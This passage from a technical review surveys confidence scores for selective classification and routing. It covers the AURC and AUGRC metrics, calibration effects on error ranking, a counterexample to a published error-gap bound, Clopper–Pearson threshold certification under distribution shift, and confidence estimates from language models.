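| DeVries and Taylor | 9.1 | 32.7 | 9.6 | 10.0 | 28.2 | 42.0 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the top probability was the best score overall. More exactly, either the plain top probability or its dropout average came first or close to first in every test that kept the classes the same. The dropout average often beat the plain version but could fail badly. With the Vision Transformer on tissue from a new hospital, it raised AURC from 6% to 30%.

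Other scores, including the largest logit and the Mahalanobis distance, did slightly better on images from unseen classes. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes. The differences in the last column look tiny partly because no score could do much better. If three-quarters of the test images come from unseen classes, even a perfect ranking has an AURC of 40%. But the Mahalanobis distance was poor at detecting ordinary mistakes. On wildlife photographs without shift, its AURC with the Vision Transformer was 18.8%, compared with 8.6% for the top probability.

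The benchmark did not include deep ensembles, so it can't show that the top probability of a single network is the best score available.

A numerical fault had made the top probability look worse than it is. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once the leading logit is about 17 above the rest. This happened to 82% of the Vision Transformer's answers on CIFAR-10, so no threshold could separate them. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, while storing the logits in 16 bits to save disk space lowered it to 0.69. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 before the softmax also reduces the number of ties.

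### Better ranking or better accuracy

A method that changes how a network learns can change which answers are wrong, as well as how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues chose AURC because it counts both effects. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than the dropout average, but the networks trained with dropout made fewer mistakes, and the dropout average had the better AURC on both datasets.

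*Towards Better Selective Classification* found that networks with a built-in abstention output, or a separate part that decides when to answer, did well because their training produced a better classifier. Ranking answers by the classifier's own outputs worked better than using those mechanisms. Jaeger and colleagues' results for Deep Gamblers fit this. On CIFAR-100, its abstention output had an AURC of 9.0%, while the dropout average of the same kind of network had a better 6.6%.

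The choice of measure can decide a close contest. Traub (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, proposes replacing selective risk with the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. Averaging this share over all coverage levels gives a measure called AUGRC. It has a simple form if we pick two cases at random and use the second one's score as the threshold. AUGRC is then the chance that the first case is wrong and passes. With error rate $r$,

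$$\text{AUGRC} = r\left[\frac{r}{2} + (1-r)(1-\text{AUROC})\right].$$

If the second case is also wrong, the first outscores it half the time. If the second case is right, the first outscores it with probability $1 - \text{AUROC}$.

A network with a 10% error rate and an AUROC of 0.90 has an AUGRC of 0.0140, while one with an 8% error rate and an AUROC of 0.88 has an AUGRC of 0.0120. The second network lets through fewer errors on average, even though its ranking is weaker. When two scores rank the same predictions, the error rate $r$ is the same for both, so the score with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC. AURC can rank the other score as better because it gives more weight to errors at low coverage. In Traub's benchmark of 13 scores on six datasets, using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the order of the scores on five datasets. Small differences in AURC, like many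 of those in the table above, are therefore weak grounds for choosing a score.

### Ranking errors with 523 classifiers

In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv used the top probability as the confidence score for 523 pretrained classifiers, tested on ImageNet photographs without distribution shift. The classifiers differed widely. One Vision Transformer was right on 99% of its answers at 47% coverage and on 95% at 80% coverage, while EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, did not reach 95% at any coverage.

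Overall accuracy is a misleading way to choose between some of these networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL was more accurate at full coverage than a smaller Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32-SAM, and had a better AURC. But ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% accuracy at every coverage below 50%. Of the two, only ViT-B/32-SAM is usable in a system that must be at least 95% accurate on the answers it keeps.

Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one part of their training. Distillation, which trains a network to match another network's outputs, improved AUROC and ECE more than the other training methods they compared, such as pretraining on a larger dataset. It often helped even when the other network was much worse on both measures.

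Low calibration error was an unreliable sign of good ranking. Across all the networks, higher AUROC tended to accompany lower ECE (a rank correlation of −0.44). The correlation was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiTs, a type of transformer. Choosing the best-calibrated XCiT would thus tend to give worse ranking.

Dropout consistently lowered AUROC in this study, although it often helped in Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark. The choice of confidence score may partly explain the difference. Galil and colleagues ranked answers by the entropy of the averaged probabilities, not by the largest one. Jaeger and colleagues tested both on CIFAR-100 and found an AURC of 7.2% for the entropy and 6.7% for the largest averaged probability, compared with 7.0% for the plain top probability. Because they used AURC, their results also reflect the gain in classifier accuracy from dropout.

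### Which rival works depends on the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) later compared more of the scores designed for unfamiliar inputs in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained Vision Transformer, each on four datasets with up to 200 classes, using several training methods. They sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by how much the images differed from the training images.

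For ordinary mistakes on familiar classes, scores computed from the class probabilities did best with both networks. The top probability and GEN, a form of entropy, were both in the leading group. A statistical test ranked the scores in each setting and grouped those that did not differ significantly. Scores in the same group may still differ by amounts the test could not detect.

For unseen classes, the best score depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were. With the convolutional network, the largest logit worked well on the near datasets. On the middle and far datasets, the best scores compared an input's features with the typical features of each class, with its nearest training examples, or with the boundary between classes. With the Vision Transformer, two other scores were more consistent. One measures the size of the network's gradients, and the other measures how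 well a compressed description of the training features reproduces the new input's features.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate this to how tightly the features of each class cluster. In the convolutional network trained on 200 classes, images of a class lay close to the class average, so images from unseen classes tended to fall between the clusters. The transformer's clusters were looser, which made distance from a class average less informative. The two networks differed in both architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered.

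Dropout again gave mixed results. On familiar images, it raised the lowest AUGRC from 0.0039 to 0.0045 with ten classes and lowered it from 0.097 to 0.091 with 200 classes. Each figure is the best result among many combinations of score and training method, so an engineer who has to choose a combination in advance should expect a worse result.

A router may therefore need the top probability to catch likely mistakes on familiar classes and a separate feature-based score to catch inputs outside those classes. No single score was best at both in this study or in Jaeger and colleagues'.

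### Why calibration can help or harm error detection

Zhu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that popular calibration methods often made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, but Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually raised AUROC. Both findings can be right because calibration methods differ in how they change the ranking of answers by confidence.

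Calibration that applies a strictly increasing function to the score does not change the ranking, so it does not affect error detection as long as the same function is applied to the threshold.

A calibration map can do harm if it gives different scores the same value. Histogram binning replaces every score in a bin with the bin's measured accuracy, so 0.91 and 0.99 might both become 0.95, and a threshold could no longer separate them. Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning and vector scaling, which adjusts each class's logit separately. They cite experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues in which both methods consistently lowered AUROC. A few months earlier, however, Rabanser's thesis had listed vector scaling and a type of binning among the ways to improve ranking. Methods applied during training, such as blending pairs of training images, change the network itself and can improve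 or worsen both its accuracy and its ranking.

Temperature scaling is not a map of this kind when there are more than two classes. Let $d_j$ be the distance from the leading logit down to the logit of class $j$. The top probability at temperature $T$ is

$$s_T(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where the leading class contributes 1 to the sum. Rabanser and Papernot give two inputs that change places:

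| Input | Logits | Top probability at $T = 1$ | Top probability at $T = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| B | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

At a low temperature, the ranking depends mostly on the gap between the leading logit and the runner-up. This gap is 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so A ranks higher. At a high temperature, the ranking depends mostly on the average gap between the leading logit and those of the other classes. This average is 1 for A and 1.55 for B, so B ranks higher.

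Two inputs are tied only at isolated temperatures, but a single tie can reverse their order over a wide range. A and B tie at about $T = 1.7$, and B ranks higher at every temperature above that. The rarity of ties therefore does not support the suggestion in Rabanser and Papernot's appendix that only a vanishingly small share of inputs can swap. How much these swaps matter has to be measured. The effect was negligible in Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 networks. On ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes, Galil and colleagues saw clearer gains, although networks with a fitted temperature above 1 tended to get worse. A temperature below 1 gives the runner-up more weight, which may be why it helps.

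In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) looked for stronger repairs that need no retraining by testing scores computed from the logits of 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. The most successful repair divided each input's logits by a measure of their overall size, then used the largest result as the score. Because the divisor varies by input, this can change how answers are ranked by confidence much more than a single shared temperature can. It markedly improved results for networks whose top probability had ranked errors badly, and afterwards a network's results depended almost entirely on its accuracy.

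### Five reasons for falling short of the ceiling

Rabanser and Papernot ask why a classifier falls short of the oracle ceiling at a given coverage. They divide the gap among five sources:

- Noise: the input does not determine the label, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.
- Model weakness: the network gives wrong answers where a better one would be right.
- Ranking: the score accepts some cases that are less likely to be right than cases it rejects.
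- Sampling: results on a finite dataset vary by chance.
- Optimisation and shift: training stops short of the best fit, or the data change afterwards.

For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of class 1 and $q(x)$ the chance that the model's answer is right. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that the score accepts at coverage $c$, and $A^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $q$. The paper defines

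$$\varepsilon_{\text{noise}} = E[\,1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A\,],$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{model}} = E[\,|q - \eta| \mid A\,],$$

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = E[\,q \mid A^*\,] - E[\,q \mid A\,],$$

and states that the gap is at most the sum of these three terms. For a gap measured on $n$ test cases, it adds a sampling term that shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as much data.

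Choosing the threshold on a limited sample adds further variation. With 1,000 validation cases and a target coverage of 80%, actual coverage will typically miss the target by about 1.3 percentage points. This is one reason certified thresholds include a safety margin.

The paper gives an upper limit on the effect of a shift, based on the distance between the old and new data as measured by the kinds of function the model can compute. A large shift towards easier inputs could still leave the gap unchanged or make it smaller.

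### A case that breaks the stated bound

Suppose class 1 has a probability of 0.1 for every input, and the model always answers "class 1". It is right on 10% of cases, and so is any selection it makes, because every input is equally uncertain. At 10% coverage the oracle ceiling is 1, so the gap is $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. The three terms are much smaller:

- The noise term is $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$.
- The model term is $|0.1 - 0.1| = 0$.
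- The ranking term is 0, because no selection is better than any other.

The bound therefore says that 0.9 is at most 0.1, which is false.

The error lies in the model term, which compares the model's chance of being right with the probability of class 1. The two are equal whenever the model predicts class 1, however bad that prediction is. In this example, a model that always made the better prediction, class 0, would be right 90% of the time and have a model term of 0.8.

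The appendix uses the same definitions, so it doesn't solve the problem. Its proof also assumes that a model with accuracy $a$ is certain to be right on at least a share $a$ of inputs, but the model in the example is right on 10% of cases without being certain to be right on any. For more than two classes, the appendix uses the largest class probability in an inequality. This inequality fails when the model is wrong on an input where that probability is 0.9, because it would require 0.9 to be at most 0.1.

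Replacing $\eta$ in the model term with the larger class probability, $\max(\eta, 1-\eta)$, makes the bound true. In the example, the model term becomes $|0.1 - 0.9| = 0.8$, and the sum is 0.9, exactly the gap. The same change works for every two-class model, because the noise and model terms then add up to the selective risk:

$$E[\,1 - \max(\eta, 1-\eta) \mid A\,] + E[\,\max(\eta, 1-\eta) - q \mid A\,] = E[\,1 - q \mid A\,].$$

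The oracle ceiling is never above 1, so the gap cannot exceed the selective risk.

However, the repaired bound is loose. It already holds without the ranking term, so adding that term counts ranking errors twice. At full coverage the gap is always zero, but the bound equals the model's error rate. A more useful version keeps the division into noise, model weakness and ranking but redefines the terms, measuring noise and model weakness on $A^*$, the inputs that a perfect ranking would accept. The three terms then add up exactly to the selective risk, which equals the gap whenever coverage is no higher than the model's accuracy.

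### Tests of each source

Rabanser and Papernot's experiments don't depend on the theorem. To study noise, they used CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which add new human labels to the CIFAR photographs, and selected the 10%, 25% and 50% of images with the noisiest labels. Accuracy at a given coverage was lower where the labels were noisier. Images that people label inconsistently may also be blurred or unusual, so the test doesn't fully separate noise from model weakness.

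To study model weakness, they compared networks of different sizes. Larger networks came closer to the ceiling on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of cars, as did the larger of two Gemma 3 language models (4 billion and 12 billion parameters) on multiple-choice questions. But excess AURC also changes with accuracy, so the table compares each measured value with $-a\ln a$, the value for a random ranking at the same accuracy $a$.

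| Questions | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Random ranking | Share of random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 billion | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| ARC-Challenge | 12 billion | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| MMLU | 4 billion | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| MMLU | 12 billion | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

By this comparison, the larger model's top probability was no better at ranking errors than the smaller model's. The gap shrank because the larger model made fewer errors.

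The smaller model's excess AURC on MMLU was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A random ranking never has an excess AURC above 0.37, so the top probability was of little use on the noisiest questions. The researchers grouped the questions by how well people and language models agreed, which partly selects questions that language models get wrong.

For ranking, ensembles beat temperature scaling on CIFAR-100, lowering excess AURC by 16% to 24% depending on the network. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts the labels of uncertain examples as the network learns, lowered it by 6% to 15%. Some of the gain from both methods may come from higher accuracy.

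Rabanser and Papernot also tested more directly whether the networks contained information about errors that the top probability missed. They trained a small extra network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features, and tracked how much the extra network's advantage over the top probability grew during training. On CIFAR-10 it hardly grew for any method. On CIFAR-100 it grew substantially for the plain and temperature-scaled networks, but not for ensembles or self-adaptive training. On the car photographs, the extra network added little to the ensembles but more to every other method. They measured the advantage in squared error, which correcting overconfidence also reduces. But the advantage remained after temperature scaling, so a single correction for overconfidence can't explain all of it.

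The tests of shift used corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with 15 kinds of corruption pooled at each severity, and Camelyon17 tissue images from a hospital outside the training data. The gap widened as the corruption became more severe, and it was also wider at the new hospital. Rabanser and Papernot describe the classifiers as becoming "over-confidently wrong", but their accuracy-coverage curves can't show overconfidence because they depend only on the order of the scores. The curves also don't show how much of the widening came from worse ranking, since a fall in accuracy usually widens the gap too. In Jaeger and colleagues' results on Camelyon17, the top probability's AURC, which reflects both accuracy and ranking, rose from 1.0% to 14.3% at the new hospital.

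Ensembles have the best evidence of any alternative here, but they do not solve the problem of distribution shift. The ensembles of simple classifiers on frozen satellite features removed little of the overconfidence under cloud. Ensembles also use compute that could go to routing. If a large model uses ten times as much compute per case as a small one, running five small networks on every case uses as much as running one small network and sending 40% of cases to the large model. An ensemble is worth using as a router only if its better ranking and accuracy help more than the extra referrals that the same compute would allow.

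Combining the outputs of copies of one network, saved at different points in its training, takes less computation than training several networks, but each saved copy still has to process the input. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a score based on such copies beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks for images, regression and time series.

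## Error guarantees for a confidence threshold

A confidence score ranks cases, but an operator still has to choose a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure chooses it from held-out labelled cases and guarantees, with high probability, that selective risk on future cases will stay below a chosen target. The procedure works with any score, but it requires the held-out and future cases to be independent draws from the same population.

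### From counted errors to an upper bound

Take one threshold, fixed before anyone looks at the labels. The classifier accepts $n$ of the held-out cases and gets $k$ of them wrong. Since $k/n$ may be low by luck, the procedure finds the largest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few errors. It solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \delta$$

for $b$. The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true rate is $b$. If the true selective risk were higher than $b$, a count this low would have a probability below $\delta$. So $b$ is an upper bound on the risk with confidence $1-\delta$, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound.

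With no errors, the sum reduces to $(1-b)^n$. Since $0.95^{59} = 0.0485$ and $0.95^{58} = 0.0510$, the operator needs at least 59 accepted cases without an error to certify a risk below 5% at 95% confidence. One error raises the requirement to 93 accepted cases, and four errors raise it to 181. Rejected cases don't count, so at 60% coverage the operator needs about 100 labelled cases to get 59 accepted ones.

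### The price of trying several thresholds

Operators usually want the lowest threshold that meets the target, but each threshold they try is another chance to pass by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the $m$ held-out cases by confidence and run a binary search. They compute the bound at the middle case, lower the threshold if the bound is under the target, raise it if not, and repeat. To account for the repeated tries, they divide $\delta$ by the number of steps, which is about $\log_2 m$, or 13 for 5,000 cases. At 95% confidence, this raises the number of error-free cases needed from 59 to 109.

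Dividing by 13 would be enough if the 13 thresholds were fixed in advance, but the search picks each one using errors on the same cases, and the proof does not account for this. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives two methods that avoid the problem. One is to fix a list of thresholds before looking at the calibration labels and divide $\delta$ by the length of the list. The other is to choose a threshold on development data and then certify it once, at the full $\delta$, on separate calibration cases.

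Geifman and El-Yaniv ran their procedure with $\delta = 0.001$. With a 1% target on CIFAR-10, the classifier kept 78.6% of test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a 5% target on ImageNet, a ResNet-50 kept 48.8% and got 4.7% wrong. But the bounds they report are too low for the stated confidence. The CIFAR-10 classifier made about 31 errors on roughly 3,900 accepted held-out images. The equation gives a bound of about 1.5% for those counts, but they report 0.99%. For the ImageNet network, the equation gives about 5.4%, and they report 5.0%. Meeting the targets at the stated confidence would have required higher thresholds, which would have reduced coverage.

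Without the correction, error can exceed its limit more often than the guarantee allows. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a 10% error limit at 95% confidence for language models answering school science questions. Their baseline tested 100 thresholds and used the most permissive one that passed an uncorrected bound. Test error exceeded 10% in 11% of random splits for Qwen3-4B and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B, instead of at most about 5%. The missing correction is a likelier cause, along with chance variation in the small test set, than the equally small calibration set of about 586 questions that Salem and colleagues blame. The Clopper–Pearson bound is valid at any sample size. Halving $\delta$ reduced the share of splits over the limit for Qwen from 11% to 5.4%.

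*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) certifies thresholds for a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.9% accuracy and corrects for all 315 rules it considers. These rules combine five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes, and each is tested at $\delta = 0.05/315$. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target error rate, the chosen entropy rule accepted 846 images, of which 15 were misclassified. The corrected upper bound on the error rate was 4.03%, compared with about 2.7% without the correction. On the test set, the rule accepted 84.82% of images, with an observed error rate of 2.05%.

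The table shows how test coverage at the 5% target depended on the number of calibration images.

| Score | 250 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 70.8% | 80.4% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Both, combined with feature distance | None certified | 67.7% | 80.6% |
| Feature distance alone | None certified | None certified | 62.0% |

With the correction for 315 rules, a threshold must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error to certify an error rate of at most 5%. With only 250 calibration images, a score can pass only if the two-thirds of images it ranks as most confident contain no errors. A few confident mistakes therefore leave a weak score with no coverage. *ShiftGuard* used no shifted data, and Gogulapati trained the network with only one random seed.

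### When the mix of cases changes

The guarantee applies only to the population the calibration cases came from. Suppose 95% of accepted cases are easy, with a 1% error rate, and 5% are hard, with a 20% error rate. Selective risk is 1.95%, and a large enough calibration set will certify a 5% limit. If the accepted mix changes to 60% easy and 40% hard, selective risk at the same threshold rises to 8.6%. Adding calibration cases from the old mix would only bring the bound closer to 1.95%.

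Salem and colleagues produced this failure by calibrating on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a mix that was 50% hard and 17% easy. Test error exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama, compared with 11% and 9% without a shift. They had defined difficulty by the same score they thresholded, which could itself have caused the failure. When they used another model's score to define difficulty, test error exceeded the limit in 31% of trials for Qwen and 36% for Llama.

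Changing the prompt to ask Qwen to reason step by step did more damage. Coverage fell from 87% to 67%, yet 20.3% of the answers above the old threshold were wrong. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7% and coverage to 36%.

### Wrong calibration labels

When calibration labels contain mistakes, the bound limits how often accepted answers disagree with the recorded labels, which may differ from how often the answers are wrong. Random mistakes usually make the bound too high, which reduces coverage. Salem and colleagues flipped 1%, 5% and 10% of Qwen's calibration labels, and coverage fell from 84.9% to 83.0%, 56.6% and 8.5% respectively. At the highest rate, the flipped labels alone cause enough disagreement to about reach the 10% error limit.

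Mistakes that annotators share with the classifier make the bound too low, which is more dangerous than making it too high. This could happen if annotators review answers that the classifier has already filled in. Suppose the classifier gets 80 of 1,000 accepted cases wrong and the annotators approve 60 of those errors. Only 20 errors are counted, so the 95% bound is 2.9% although the true rate is 8%. Collecting more labels in the same way would not correct the bound.

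### Reweighting the old cases

Under covariate shift, engineers can also use density-ratio weights to certify a threshold from old labelled cases. In the easy/hard example, accepted easy cases get a weight of 0.60/0.95, or 0.63, and accepted hard cases get 0.40/0.05, or 8. This gives the correct error rate of 8.6%. However, the 50 hard cases in every 1,000 now carry 40% of the weight, so the usual formula gives an effective sample size of only about 280. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) derives a bound for weighted calibration data. Large weights require more data, capping them introduces bias, and estimated weights need an extra allowance for error.

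A limit on selective risk alone can be met by abstaining on almost everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, therefore also require the system to answer at least a share $\beta$ of new cases. Let $\alpha$ be the risk limit, $w$ the weight of an old case, $S$ equal 1 if the classifier accepts it and 0 if not, and $L$ equal 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if right. As long as the system accepts some cases, selective risk on the new data is at most $\alpha$ exactly when

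$$E_{\text{old}}[\,w\,S\,(L - \alpha)\,] \le 0.$$

The procedure computes an upper confidence bound on this average from old labelled cases and a lower confidence bound on coverage from new unlabelled ones. It certifies a threshold if both bounds meet their limits, with a margin for errors in the weights, and otherwise certifies none. Certification needs more cases when the required coverage is close to the highest coverage possible at risk $\alpha$. Halving this gap takes about four times as many labelled and unlabelled cases.

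The weights are the main obstacle. Liu and colleagues prove that if the weights are unknown, no valid procedure can reliably certify every achievable target, however much data it has. This holds even if no input has become more than twice as common. Their practical method assumes that engineers can divide the inputs in advance into groups that each have a constant weight.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the procedure certified a threshold in 583 with exact weights but in only 8 with estimated weights. None of these certificates failed. A simple plug-in rule with no such guarantee had statistically significant violations in 662 settings, and a weighted conformal method had them in 40. On a real shift from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news articles (NewsQA), the procedure certified no threshold. A later analysis estimated that the required coverage was not achievable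 at the risk limit, so more data probably would not have changed the outcome.

### Conformal guarantees and separate thresholds for groups

Conformal methods rely on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and new cases together would not change their joint distribution. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, use calibration data to compute a non-negative number $V$ for each new case, built so that $E[L V] \le 1$. The system accepts the case if $V \ge 1/\alpha$. An accepted case then has $\alpha V \ge 1$, so

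$$P(\text{accepted and wrong}) \le \alpha\,E[L V] \le \alpha.$$

This guarantee limits the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong, which can be much lower than selective risk. A system that accepts 100 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 of those 100 wrong meets a 4% limit, but its selective risk is 40%. A second version adds a multiple-testing step to control the expected error rate among the accepted cases in a batch.

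Both of Bai and Jin's guarantees hold on average over calibration samples. If the average risk is 5%, some calibration samples can still produce a risk of 7%, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's kind of guarantee limits how often that happens. Bai and Jin handle covariate shift by weighting the calibration cases by the density ratio, so their method has the same difficulty when the weights are unknown.

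If only the mix of groups changes, a separate threshold for each group removes the need for weights. When every group's selective risk is at most 10%, so is the selective risk of any mixture of the groups. In Salem and colleagues' test with more hard questions, separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the violations from 47% and 32% of trials to none.

Salem and colleagues' full method also corrects for the number of groups and can fall back on a threshold for a broader group. On unshifted data it had no violations for Qwen or Llama, but coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence was less informative, coverage fell from 29.4% to 8.4%. The groups are bands of the confidence score itself, so each band must in effect meet the limit separately, and very reliable answers in one band can no longer make up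 for weaker ones in another. The protection also ends if accuracy changes within a group, as it might with a new prompt.

### Scores designed for shifted inputs

A better score can raise the coverage that a certificate allows, but it doesn't extend the certificate to new data. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) proposes the gap between the two largest logits, $z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$, as the score. A second version first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer, which makes the gap a difference in distances to the class boundaries. Changing the softmax temperature can reorder inputs ranked by top probability, but not those ranked by either gap.

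Liang and colleagues tested a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs of unseen classes, which they call label shift. Selective risk with the top probability rose sharply at the lowest coverages, almost to the error rate at full coverage, while with the two gap scores it kept falling. In a simpler test on four clusters of points, the gap scores' advantage survived small random displacements of the points but disappeared at high coverage when the displacements were large. Both experiments tested how well the scores rank predictions, and the researchers leave the choice of threshold to future work.

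Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, train a separate network to accept only cases on which the classifier's probability is reliable. For example, a patient with a true 30% risk of cancer is a good case to accept if the classifier outputs 30%, even though the outcome is uncertain. They trained the network on artificially altered copies of the training data and tested it on other kinds of change. Compared with selecting by confidence, the method reduced a summary measure of calibration error across coverage levels by 18–25%. They state that it is not guaranteed to work on new kinds of shift.

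Some theoretical methods give guarantees even when new inputs differ arbitrarily from the old ones. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes one, PQ learning, which uses old labelled cases and new unlabelled ones to find a classifier that makes few errors on the new data and rejects few of the old cases. PQ learning does not guarantee coverage on the new data, so the classifier may reject nearly all of it.

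### Fresh labels from deployment

Labelling new cases removes the need to know how the data changed. Salem and colleagues moved Llama from MMLU-Pro, a harder set of multiple-choice questions, to the school science questions and calibrated it in three ways. The table shows coverage under a 10% error limit.

| Calibration data | 25 new labels | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0% | 27.7% | 55.9% | 68.2% | 70.4% |
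| Old and new labels pooled | 32.7% | 33.7% | 35.8% | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| Old labels, reweighted | 37.8% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% | 37.7% |

Twenty-five labels are too few to certify any threshold here, because a 10% error limit requires at least 29 accepted cases with no errors. With 100 or more labels, using only the new questions allowed much more coverage than either method that included the old ones. The old questions were harder, so including them kept the threshold too strict. If they had been easier, pooling them with the new ones could have made it too lax.

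A guarantee computed from fresh labels stops applying when the data change again. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a shift detector that needs no labels. The detector computes a bound on coverage from the original data and signals a shift when a window of new cases violates that bound. It will miss a change that raises selective risk but leaves coverage the same.

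Two other methods keep collecting labels or feedback. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) requests labels for some recent cases and computes an upper bound on selective risk in that window. The bound is valid whenever the operator checks it, so the operator can stop requesting labels as soon as it is low enough. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) adjusts the abstention rule from partial user feedback, even if an adversary chooses the questions. Its guarantee covers selective risk over the whole run, so the risk can still exceed the target in a given week.

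Choosing between confidence scores can take far more fresh labels than certifying one threshold. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, counts the labels needed to be certain which score has the lowest AUGRC on a fixed set of cases. For pretrained image classifiers, this took 68–91% of 10,000 labels, or 50–67% when the chosen score's AUGRC could be up to 0.0005 worse than the best. Accuracy comparisons depend only on cases where the models' answers differ, while AUGRC comparisons also depend on shared mistakes that the scores rank differently. A random sample would need fewer labels if the operator accepted a small chance of choosing the wrong score. Even so, an operator with a few hundred labels will usually do better to choose a score beforehand and use the labels to certify its threshold.

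## Language-model routers and classifiers in use

A language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of answers. At each step, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Engineers who want to route its answers by top probability must first decide which of these probabilities to use.

### When the answer is a single letter

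In the simple case of a multiple-choice question, the model answers with a letter, which is one token, and the top probability is the one it gives to that token. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, put questions from five datasets to 14 chat models and recorded the probability of the chosen letter among all tokens in the vocabulary. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, rescale the probabilities of the valid letters to sum to 1. If a model gives 0.45 to "A", 0.15 to "B" and 0.40 to tokens that are not answer letters, its top probability is 0.45 by the first definition and 0.75 by the second, so a threshold chosen for one will not suit the other.

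Most of the 14 models were clearly overconfident. How well the top probability ranked their errors varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC of the top probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 59.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

Across all 14 models, the more accurate ones ranked their errors better (a correlation of 0.83) but were not reliably better calibrated (−0.21, indistinguishable from zero). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect error ranking, but not calibration, to improve as models improve. That expectation calls for some caution, because SOLAR and Mixtral both ranked errors worse than the less accurate Llama 2 70B.

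These models also date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning. A model that reasons first has usually stated its conclusion before it produces its answer letter, so the letter's probability can be close to 1 even if the reasoning is unsound.

Abstaining improved the models' scores on average in a test that deducted one or two points for each wrong answer, with the threshold chosen using only 20 labelled questions. Twenty questions are far too few to certify an error rate.

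### What chat training does to the probabilities

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that language models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that further training to follow instructions and please human raters damages calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and so reward guessing. It also cites evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from the user.

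After this training, a model's probabilities still partly rank right answers above wrong ones, but there is little evidence on how much of this ability remains. Plaut and colleagues tested only the chat versions, so their AUROCs can't show how much the models lost. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured the entropy of a chat model's token probabilities on 790 questions and found an ECE of 0.182 and an AUROC of 0.599. It argues that feedback training compresses entropy into a narrow range for both right and wrong answers, which ruins calibration but preserves some of the ranking.

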